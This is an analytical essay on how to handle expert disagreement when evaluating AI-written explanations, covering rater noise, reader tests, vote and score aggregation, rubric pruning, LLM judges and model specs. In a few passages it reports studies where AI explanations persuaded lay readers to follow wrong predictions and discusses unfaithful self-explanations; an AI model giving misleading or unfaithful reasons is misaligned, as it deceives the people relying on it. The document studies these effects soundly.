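A developer can tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time. The experts should first rate a batch of explanations independently. Wahid and colleagues warn that social influence can spread errors when doctors discuss cases as a group, and suggest that the doctors write down their recommendations beforehand.

Next, the developer tells the experts who the explanations are for and what they are meant to do, and the experts rate the batch again. Disagreements that disappear probably came from different assumptions about the reader. The developer should add any missing facts about the case in a separate round, to be able to tell which addition helped. The experts should also rate some explanations again with nothing added, because their ratings may change anyway.

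The developer then gives the same expert some of the items again, unchanged. Waiting a few weeks and mixing them with new items makes the expert less likely to remember the earlier ratings. How often experts contradict themselves indicates how unsteady their judgement is.

An easier check doesn't require anyone to judge the same item twice. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) measured how each person's appraisals of emotional scenarios differed from the average, then compared those differences between two random halves of the person's scenarios. The correlation was 0.66, which means much of the disagreement was stable. However, these people weren't experts, and the method only detects habits that recur across items, so it would miss a doctor's unusual reaction to one explanation.

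Asking experts to choose the better of two explanations, instead of judging each one separately, tests whether they disagree because they have different thresholds for a good explanation. The choice doesn't require a threshold, so experts who differ only in their thresholds should mostly agree.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) shows why this step can be necessary. Three psychiatrists rated the same 360 AI responses on a five-point scale. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the responses a 2 for how well they handled boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. The two might rank the responses in the same order but have different thresholds, or they might disagree completely. Nearly identical ratings reveal very little about how someone ranks the responses, but asking them to choose between pairs would reveal it.

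The last step is to ask the experts for their reasons. Interviews with the psychiatrists showed that they disagreed because they used different frameworks to evaluate a response, which the scores alone couldn't have revealed. Reasons can also expose an assumption that nobody thought to test.

People don't always know why they prefer something, so it's best to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis. If the family doctor says an explanation is too long, the developer can shorten it and see whether the doctor's rating changes.

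### A worked example

Suppose two experts each approve or reject 100 explanations, and they disagree on 30. The developer then specifies the intended reader, and when the experts rate the explanations again, they disagree on 18. Some weeks later, they rate all 100 again for the same reader, and each expert reverses 10 of their own previous ratings.

Subtracting 10 from 18 gives about 8 on which the experts really differ. This is approximate because a slip can also hide a real difference. Suppose each expert has a settled view of every explanation but occasionally reports the opposite. Let $s$ be the rate at which an expert contradicts themselves, $D$ the share of explanations on which the two experts' settled views differ, and $d$ the share on which their reported views differ.

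An expert contradicts themselves when they slip on exactly one of two occasions. Two experts who share a settled view split when exactly one of them slips. If both slip equally often and independently, these have the same probability, $s$. Two experts whose settled views differ will split unless exactly one of them slips, so they split with probability $1 - s$. Therefore:

$$d = D(1 - s) + (1 - D)s \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \frac{d - s}{1 - 2s} = \frac{0.18 - 0.10}{1 - 0.20} = 0.10$$

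The experts hold different views on about 10% of the explanations. Those differences cause about 9 of the 18 disagreements and slips cause the other 9, though nobody can tell from a single round which disagreements are slips.

If the experts were equally inconsistent before the developer named the reader, the same formula shows that they really differed on (0.30 − 0.10)/0.80, or 25%, of the explanations. Naming the reader therefore resolved real differences on about 15% of the explanations, slightly more than the 12% drop in splits, from 30 to 18. This assumes that the experts wouldn't have converged just by rating the explanations a second time.

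The 10% estimate also assumes that the experts' settled views did not change between the two ratings. If the experts remembered their earlier answers, they would contradict themselves less often than they otherwise would, and the formula would overstate the real difference. If a confusing sentence tends to make both experts slip at once, their slips cause fewer disagreements, and the real difference is larger than 10%.

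The formula also assumes that slips are equally likely on every explanation, but they are probably more common on borderline ones. Suppose each expert is completely undecided about 20 explanations and in effect tosses a coin each time they judge one. Each would still contradict themselves on about 10. If the two experts are undecided about different explanations, they would split on about 20, which is enough to account for all 18 splits without any settled difference between them.

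Even if every assumption holds, 100 explanations is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the real difference is roughly 0% to 20%.

The formula also shows how much the lack of repeat ratings matters for HealthBench, where physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They really differ on about 16% of cases if they contradict themselves 10% of the time, but on only about 4% if they do so 20% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20–40% of the variation they couldn't explain, but they base this on the pathologists' repeat diagnoses. Their highest priority for future research is to collect repeat ratings from the same physicians.

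## Does expert approval show that an explanation helps its reader?

Experts disagree partly about how a reader will react. The emergency physician expects any mention of a strained muscle to keep the woman with the swollen calf at home, and the family doctor expects it to calm her. Polling more doctors would show only which prediction is more popular. Testing both versions of the explanation on readers could show that one doctor is wrong, or that both are right.

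### What a reader test can measure

To test whether an explanation helps its reader, researchers need an outcome to measure. They can check comprehension, for instance by asking the woman afterwards what the scan is for. They can also check whether readers make better decisions, such as going for a scan when they need one. Another option is to deliberately give readers a wrong answer, such as advice to stretch the calf and wait a week, and count how many notice. If the explanation is for a refused request, researchers can check whether it helps the person fix the problem or contest the decision.

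A reader can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, someone who fully understands an explanation of a wrong answer may end up worse off than someone who gave up halfway through.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses "utility" to mean whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. An expert can judge whether an explanation is plausible and medically accurate, but has to guess at its utility.

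### Explanations modelled on the experts' own

Expert approval may be a poor sign of an explanation's utility, because explanations that imitate experts can increase trust without improving accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested 116 clinicians with an AI system that looked for melanoma, a skin cancer, and explained its predictions much as a dermatologist would. Compared with an AI that gave no explanations, it made the clinicians more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system, but no more accurate. The increase in trust correlated with how closely the AI's explanations matched the clinicians' own.

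A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a small benefit. Among 76 dermatologists, average accuracy rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22, though some of those changes are probably due to chance.

In both studies the readers were clinicians, so neither shows what the explanations would do for a patient.

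### Lay people and physicians looking at skin lesions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of reader in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. (The lead author is not the Xu who studied the two human-rights lawyers.)

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photos and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI system also gave a prediction, which was right for ten of the photos and wrong for two. Everyone saw the prediction and how confident the system was. Depending on their group, they saw nothing more, a heat map of the regions that mattered to the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

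| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not the AI was right. The overall differences between formats are not statistically reliable, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations did more harm than the bare prediction, and that difference is reliable (p = 0.035).

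The overall column also depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is $p$, the advantage of the written explanation over the bare prediction is:

$$(13.4 - 8.6)\,p - (21.1 - 14.6)(1 - p) = 4.8p - 6.5(1-p)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above about 0.58. In the experiment $p$ was 0.83, so the written explanation helped overall. If the AI had been right half the time, the explanation would have done more harm than good, assuming people reacted the same way. An expert who reads and approves of a single explanation cannot tell what $p$ is.

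Three dermatologists had scored the explanations for correctness and for how well they could support a diagnosis. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.42 on correctness and 0.37 on diagnostic support. Lay people trusted the written explanations regardless of these scores. When the AI was right, written explanations that the dermatologists considered poor still raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. Lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the research.

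GPT-4V only wrote reasons for whatever the other system had predicted. It rarely invented clinical signs. More often it cited real criteria that the photo only partly met, such as one half of a mole not matching the other. A reader who has just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign will probably find such a reason convincing.

### Were the physicians really resistant?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming, from a long list of possibilities, the disease shown in a photo. The AI's predictions raised the share who named the right disease first by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5%. Here the written explanation helped least, with a gain of 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy.

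Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers treat it as part of the evidence.

That is plausible, but the accuracy figures support it less than they seem to. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but the accuracy score doesn't change. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

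The one clear benefit of the written explanations for physicians was that their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. For lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Other experiments have had more encouraging results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, 2026) found that step-by-step explanations improved physicians' accuracy on radiology cases by 7.2% compared with no explanation, and by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses. The list therefore did no better than no explanation, though a panel of doctors might well have approved it, since doctors routinely reason by comparing possible diagnoses. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations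 in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, explanations of wrong predictions sometimes even led lay readers to the right answer.

The skin-lesion data are also from 2024, and the prompt may have made GPT-4V sound especially confident. Newer models may produce different explanations, so the exact numbers probably won't apply to them.

### Readers' own approval

A developer might decide to skip the experts and ask readers which explanations they find helpful. This has much the same problem.

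In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight claims with an AI system that was right about half of them. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or decide the claim needed more research. One group read explanations of why the AI had reached its verdict, another read explanations of why it was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used as evidence.

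| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none, but they were no better at telling when to use the AI's verdict. The explanations also led them to open less of the evidence. That could be a benefit, since they did about as well with less reading, or a drawback, since they did less checking.

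This is discouraging for a norm like "state the main uncertainty", but doesn't refute it. With about 70 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference as large as the one between 39% and 32%. The uncertainty explanations were also awkward. Readers of one were told that the words "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim, and some participants found the explanations confusing. A clearer sentence about what the AI didn't know might have worked better.

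Readers' preferences also depend on the decision being explained. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had 698 lay people in the United States each rank six styles of explanation for one of six decisions. Complete explanations, which listed every cause, came first overall. But people who read about a refused loan preferred to hear what would have got it approved, or how the applicant differed from someone who was approved. For a late arrival predicted by a driving app, a comparison with the user's normal journey did about as well as the complete list. Preferences also varied from person to person, and some people favoured whichever explanation named the factor they already thought mattered, such as income in the loan decision.

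These are preferences about imagined decisions, just as clinicians' stated preferences are. They can tell a developer which explanations people will want to read.

### A true reason that doesn't help

Asking a better question can narrow the gap between approval and usefulness. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for refused requests, such as applications for benefits or for access to a document.

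In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Their assets are above the $100,000 limit, and they own a home they could live in. Either fact is enough to bar them. The model's explanation, that their assets are too high, is true. But if the family gets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse them again because of the home.

Suppose the rules give $n$ separate reasons for a refusal, and each reason $R_i$ is a set of facts that together are enough to cause it. Let $\Delta$ be the facts that the explanation mentions and the applicant could change while still asking for the same thing. Changing them can reverse the decision only if they break every reason:

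$$\Delta \cap R_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, n$$

The housing explanation addresses the first reason but not the second. In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar V tested, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of refusals with several reasons.

Three LLM judges then rated 20 models' explanations of such refusals. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5. But these ratings were little better than guessing at identifying which explanations could get a request allowed (an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62). When the judges were asked instead whether changing exactly the facts mentioned would get the request allowed, their AUCs were 0.97, 0.92 and 0.67.

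The study used language models as judges, so it doesn't measure human experts. But a housing lawyer would also have to say yes if asked whether the family's assets were too high. Instead of asking experts to approve an explanation, developers could ask them what would happen if the reader acted on it. Experts should answer this well when the outcome follows from written rules, but they may do much worse when it depends on how a frightened person reacts to a paragraph about clots.

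The result also settles, at least for refusals like these, a dispute experts might have over whether an explanation should be short and give the main reason or list every reason. If each reason is enough on its own for a refusal, an applicant who fixes only the main one will still be refused, so the short version is inadequate. Telling the models to name every rule improved all 14 of the open models that had room to improve, though the smaller ones cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3.

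The study tested whether acting on an explanation could work, but no applicants took part, so it doesn't show whether people would manage to do so. When three of the smaller models were asked exactly what the person should change, making those exact changes succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time.

### What outcomes can't settle

An expert could accept all of this and still object to using reader tests to choose between explanations. The objection is strongest for omissions that rarely matter but can be fatal. Suppose one in 1,000 readers with a swollen calf will become suddenly breathless that night, and the emergency physician wants a line telling readers to call an ambulance if that happens. In a trial with 623 readers, the number of lay people in the skin-lesion experiment, there is a 54% chance that none would need that line. But all of them would have to read it, and some would find it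 frightening. The trial would measure these drawbacks but probably miss the line's benefit to the few readers who need it.

Researchers can partly get around this by asking readers what they would do if they woke up breathless at 2 a.m., which tests whether the line works. But the physician, unlike the readers, knows how often the emergency happens and how often it kills. Medical consent follows a similar principle. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, recommends that a model instructed to edit consent material keep all the material risks and alternatives.

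This argument can justify keeping too much, because almost any sentence might matter to some reader. The Chinese physicians' rubrics had about 30 criteria per case, and an explanation that met all of them might lose most of its readers. An expert who defends a sentence on these grounds should be able to say roughly how often it matters and how bad the consequences are.

Some duties to explain also don't depend on whether the explanation changes anything. In the three benefit systems that Arunkumar V modelled, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons left the applicant with nothing they could realistically change. (These are shares of possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants.) No explanation could get such applicants approved, but few would say the agency may therefore withhold its reasons. Likewise, the tenant who lost her deposit is owed reasons even if she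 never appeals.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, trace the ethical case for explainable AI to informed consent and accountability. They argue that a model's account of its own reasoning can't serve either purpose, because it may be unfaithful, and that developers should discourage people from asking for one. This seems right for a question like "Why did you recommend a scan?" Faithfulness matters less for "Why is a scan a good idea?", since clots can travel to the lungs whatever happened inside the model. A reader test can't detect unfaithfulness, because a made-up reason that led more people to get scans would pass the test and still deceive them.

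Finally, the best format depends on which outcome the evaluator chooses. In the lay experiment, participants given written explanations were the most accurate overall but the least accurate when the AI was wrong. Physicians were least accurate with written explanations, but these explanations improved the match between their confidence and their accuracy. Two experts could accept all these results and still recommend different formats, because one cares more about the average reader and the other about the reader whom the AI misleads.

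### Disputes a reader test can close

Testing an explanation on readers can settle a dispute when the experts agree on who the explanation is for and which outcome matters, and disagree only about what effect it will have. Before the test, the two doctors should each write down what result would change their mind.

They might then give one group of readers the calf explanation that mentions the strained muscle and another group the version that leaves it out, and ask both groups whether they would go for the scan that day and how frightened they feel. If just as many people would go in each group, and those who read about the strained muscle are calmer, the emergency physician is wrong. If both groups are equally frightened, the family doctor is wrong.

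If the test showed that mentioning the strained muscle calms people but also keeps some of them at home, both doctors' predictions would be right. Their dispute would then shift from the facts to how much fear is worth causing to get one more person scanned, and testing the explanation on more readers wouldn't settle that.

Such tests need more people than most studies of explanations have included. The doctors would need about 700 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in the share who would go for the scan. People may also act differently when they have a sore leg than they say they would in a survey.

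## What happens to expert disagreement if a specification ignores it?

If a spec has no rule on whether to mention the strained muscle, the model will still learn either to mention it or to leave it out. Training needs a single score for each response, so the developer has to combine the doctors' conflicting marks. The method may be a line or two of data processing that someone chose for convenience, but different methods can lead the model to give different explanations, even when the marks are the same.

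### Majority votes

A common way to handle disagreement is to keep the label most raters chose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the effects of this in two datasets for training reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences and then score a language model's responses during its training. Raters preferred different responses in about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in one dataset and 24% of the 12,000 in the other. The requests were general, but the causes of disagreement resemble those in the doctors' dispute. In samples the researchers read by hand, differences over length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, while errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%.

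A reward model trained on the majority labels scored the two responses almost as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On a five-point helpfulness scale, it predicted an average gap of 1.57 points where raters agreed and 1.34 where some strongly preferred one response and some strongly preferred the other. A chatbot trained with this reward model would learn the majority's taste in length almost as strongly as preferences everyone shared. Training on every rater's label separately didn't solve the problem.

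The public release of the second dataset also left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so a developer who downloaded it could not have seen how far those raters disagreed.

### Averages

Averaging experts' ratings can hide their disagreement completely. The emergency physician rated the short, medium and long versions of the calf explanation 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and the family doctor rated them 9, 8 and 7. All three versions average 7. If the developer trains on those averages, all three get the same reward, and the model will probably keep writing explanations of whatever length it already tended to write.

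Adding a third doctor breaks the tie, but the winner depends on whom the developer recruits. With a second family doctor who gives the same marks as the first, the short version wins with 7.7, and the long one comes last with 7. With a second emergency physician, the long version wins with 7, and the short one comes last with 6.3.

Averaging works much better when the disagreement is mostly random. Suppose all the doctors hold the same view of an explanation, but each misjudges it one time in five. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%, compared with 80% for one doctor. Averaged scores also improve, because the random error in the mean of $n$ marks shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A developer who has checked that noise is the main cause of a disagreement can reasonably take the average.

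It's unclear whether HealthBench's physicians meet that condition. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians differ little in general strictness, so a harsh grader would barely distort an average. But without repeat marks from the same physician, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from slips, which averaging reduces, and how much comes from settled differences, which averaging hides. Even for slips, averaging two marks per case would reduce random error by only about 30%.

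An experiment with lay raters is fairly kind to averaging. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses for toxicity, among other qualities. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five different ways:

| What the models were trained on | Average change in toxicity |
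|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses that all raters scored alike | −0.039 |

Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, while majority voting was barely better than using only the first rater's ratings. The last method probably did badly partly because raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, which left it with little data. Everyone can also agree that less toxicity is better, but the two doctors disagree about which direction is an improvement.

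### Dropping disputed criteria

A developer may instead remove the criteria that graders apply inconsistently. One strict filter keeps a criterion only if every LLM judge gives the same mark as the others on every response. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, show how much this throws away. If $K$ judges each make random errors at a rate $\varepsilon$ and they grade $M$ responses, the chance that a criterion survives is:

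$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^K + \varepsilon^K\right]^M$$

Even if three judges are each right 95% of the time, the filter would keep only about 21% of criteria when they judge ten responses. It would also discard informative and uninformative criteria at the same rate.

Chen, Sun and colleagues propose a gentler filter, which estimates how often the judges agree on a criterion and keeps it if the estimate is above a threshold. On one benchmark, this raised agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74. The gain is useful if the discarded criteria were badly written, but some of it may come from removing the hardest questions. The researchers also note that consistent grading doesn't show that experts endorse a criterion.

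In the calf example, judges would probably agree about "recommend a scan today" and split over "state the main uncertainty", so a filter might remove the second criterion. A response that omitted the uncertainty would then score 1, up from 0.74 under the four-criterion rubric, and the rubric would no longer reward mentioning it.

For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people from 19 countries how a model should answer value-laden questions. The full set has about 15 criteria per question, some of them contradictory. A shorter version, pruned in a similar way, keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The short version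 contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

The short version correctly predicted which of two new responses a crowd would rank higher 76% of the time, and the full version 75%. This is only weak evidence that pruning loses little, because the researchers averaged everyone's rankings to produce the crowd's, so an unusual view had little influence on the test either.

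### Pooled comparisons work like an election

Developers who collect comparisons often fit a Bradley-Terry model, the one that turned mathematicians' choices into a scale, to everyone's choices at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the choices depend on something the model never receives, such as who the rater was or which reader they had in mind. They call this hidden context. They proved that the learned scores put responses in the same order as the Borda count, a well-known voting rule:

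$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. If raters see every pair equally often, a response with more wins overall always gets a higher score, because fitting the model adjusts the scores until each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small correction.

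Suppose five doctors compare three versions of the calf explanation. Three of them rank A over C over B, and two rank C over B over A. The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

| Version | From the three doctors | From the two doctors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 7 |

C wins by 7 to 6, even though three of the five doctors put A first and A beats each of the other versions by three votes to two. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would predict that a doctor prefers C to A about 58% of the time, when 60% of the doctors prefer A to C.

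C may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and two doctors rank A last. But the developer never decided to favour compromises. The result also depends on B, which is nobody's first choice. If the developer had left B out, A would have beaten C by three votes to two. Raters often just compare whatever responses the model happened to generate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three doctors pretended to like C least, A would win with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4.

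Comparisons also don't record how much each choice matters to the person making it. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on students' preferences. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. If these students are 80% of the customers and each loses 1 point of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 10 points, the average student gains 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons favor omitting the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Training on average usefulness scores would have kept it in. The emergency physician's line about sudden breathlessness could disappear too, because most readers will never need it.

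Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover the average from comparisons alone. They add that giving extra weight to the strongest preferences has its own dangers. Comparisons produce the same order as averages if the differences between raters are random and affect every response alike. This is another reason not to worry much about the method when noise is the main cause of disagreement. The condition fails when raters agree about most responses and divide sharply over a few.

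### Majorities that contradict each other

Majority votes can conflict even when every expert is consistent. Suppose experts agree that an explanation should include a caveat if and only if the risk is material and the reader can act on it. The caveat here is that the woman's next long flight could cause a clot.

| | Is the risk material? | Can she act on it? | Include the caveat? |
|---|---|---|---|
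| First expert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second expert | Yes | No | No |
| Third expert | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The second expert thinks the risk is serious but that she has to fly anyway. The third thinks she could wear compression stockings but that the risk is too small to mention. A majority accepts each condition, and the two conditions together require the caveat, yet two of the three experts would leave it out.

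The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. One majority may find that a contract existed and another that the defendant broke it, even though most of the judges would rule for the defendant. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it allows every coherent set of individual views, counts all experts equally, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the experts' answers to that question.

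Asking more experts may not help. If 70 of 100 experts think the risk is material, 70 think the woman can act on it, and the two opinions are unrelated, about 49 will accept both conditions. A slight majority would then reject the caveat, even though a large majority supports each condition.

The questions on the rating form therefore determine what the model learns. If experts answer a separate question about each condition and the developer combines the majority answers, the model learns to include the caveat, but if they answer only whether the caveat belongs in the explanation, the model learns to leave it out. Either form would look like a neutral way to collect the same experts' views.

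### Vague wording leaves the choice to the grader

A spec can also leave a disagreement open, and then the graders settle it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. They gave three LLM evaluators the full OpenAI Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. The evaluators agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42), and any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%.

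In one case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm worked, and the model described a simplified version for educational purposes. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the response, but the evaluator o3 rejected it because it lacked a disclaimer that the model was not a licensed financial professional. The researchers checked examples like this and concluded that most of the disputes came from different readings of the spec rather than oversights.

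A majority vote settled disputes among the evaluators, and this choice greatly affected the measured violation rate. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, the majority judged that all five models broke the spec 9.7% of the time. When one evaluator's objection was enough to count as a violation, the figure was 49.4%. The requests were deliberately difficult and the evaluators date from 2025, so newer evaluators may agree more, especially on ordinary requests.

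A spec can also be too coarse to separate a good explanation from a poor one. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused. The evaluators judged all the responses compliant, so training on compliance alone would not favour the more helpful ones.

Developers usually check an LLM judge against human labels before relying on it, but the labels may hide that more than one answer was reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) traces this to forms that make raters pick a single option. Suppose 40 doctors think an explanation clearly meets a criterion, and 60 think either "met" or "not met" is defensible. If those 60 cautiously choose "not met", that becomes the official label,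 and a judge that answers "met" will lose credit even though all 100 doctors would have accepted its answer.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judge models selected with the standard check performed up to 31% worse than those selected by letting raters mark every option they found reasonable.

Nobody knows how often experts would use that freedom, but language models use it a lot. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" instead of choosing between two values, and they did so in 48% to 100% of cases.

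### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If vague wording causes disagreement, clarifying the clauses that judges disagree on should reduce it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in October with five LLM judges from three companies. They split each rubric into small criteria and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrite the criteria that judges disagreed on most. The procedure used no human labels. As a control, they had the same model rewrite an equal number of the other criteria.

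On SummEval, a set of expert-rated news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement between the judges from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, an increase of 0.069 (95% CI 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting the control criteria had almost no effect, so the gain depended on targeting the disputed criteria.

The judges' scores agreed with the experts' about as well after the rewriting as before. The rank correlation was 0.501 before and 0.494 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interval for the difference (−0.037 to 0.021) is consistent with a small improvement or decline.

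The procedure had no clear effect on either kind of agreement in the other two datasets, one of which was HealthBench. There the model rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the cases. Han and Kim's measure of agreement with physicians excludes the most contested cases, those on which physicians were tied (apparently about 140 of the 799).

Han and Kim suggest why the judges could agree more with each other without agreeing more with the experts. An editor who sees only the judges' disagreements can't know which reading the experts had in mind. Suppose the judges split over "state the main uncertainty" as the two doctors did. The editor might change it to "name another possible cause". All five judges would then accept "may still turn out to be a strained muscle", as the family doctor did. If the editor instead wrote "state how likely a clot is", all five would reject that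 sentence, as the emergency physician did.

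## What should a specification say where experts disagree?

OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that care includes following relevant professional norms. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules on style.

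An instruction to follow professional norms works when the profession has a norm for the situation. The emergency physician and the family doctor both follow medical norms but disagree about whether to tell the woman with the swollen calf that she may only have strained a muscle.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published a year earlier, contained more detail about explanations. OpenAI told the model to answer directly and then give its reasons where appropriate. In one example, a user asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago. OpenAI marked an estimate followed by its assumptions as compliant, the same reasoning before the estimate as a minor issue, and a bare estimate as a violation. It also told the model to express uncertainty in ordinary words and avoid percentages unless someone asked. That default would have frustrated the emergency physician, who wants the explanation to state how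 likely a clot is.

Under OpenAI's specification, the model was to give people information on medical, legal and financial questions and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The compliant answer opens by saying that dizziness has many possible causes, then names the likely one, and ends with when to see a doctor. It starts with a caveat, although the same specification favoured giving the answer first in its piano tuner example. This may be because the rule on professional advice outranked the guideline on directness, but OpenAI didn't discuss the order of a medical answer.

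Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on the model's judgement. Anthropic explains the considerations behind most behaviours instead of fixing a rule. It wants the model to sound as confident as the evidence allows, and suggests that the model ask what a conscientious and effective professional would do in its place. The two doctors are both conscientious professionals, so that question doesn't settle their disagreement.

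*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), by the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, is guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. It separates six kinds of explanation, such as the reasons for a decision, the data behind it and who is responsible for it. An organisation chooses which to put first by considering the setting, the effect on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience. These are good things to consider about a reader, but two experts could assess them all the same way and still put different explanations first.

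Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent advice on how to write a spec. A developer whose experts disagree has at least seven options, and most work well for some kinds of disagreement and badly for others.

### Requiring only what every expert accepts

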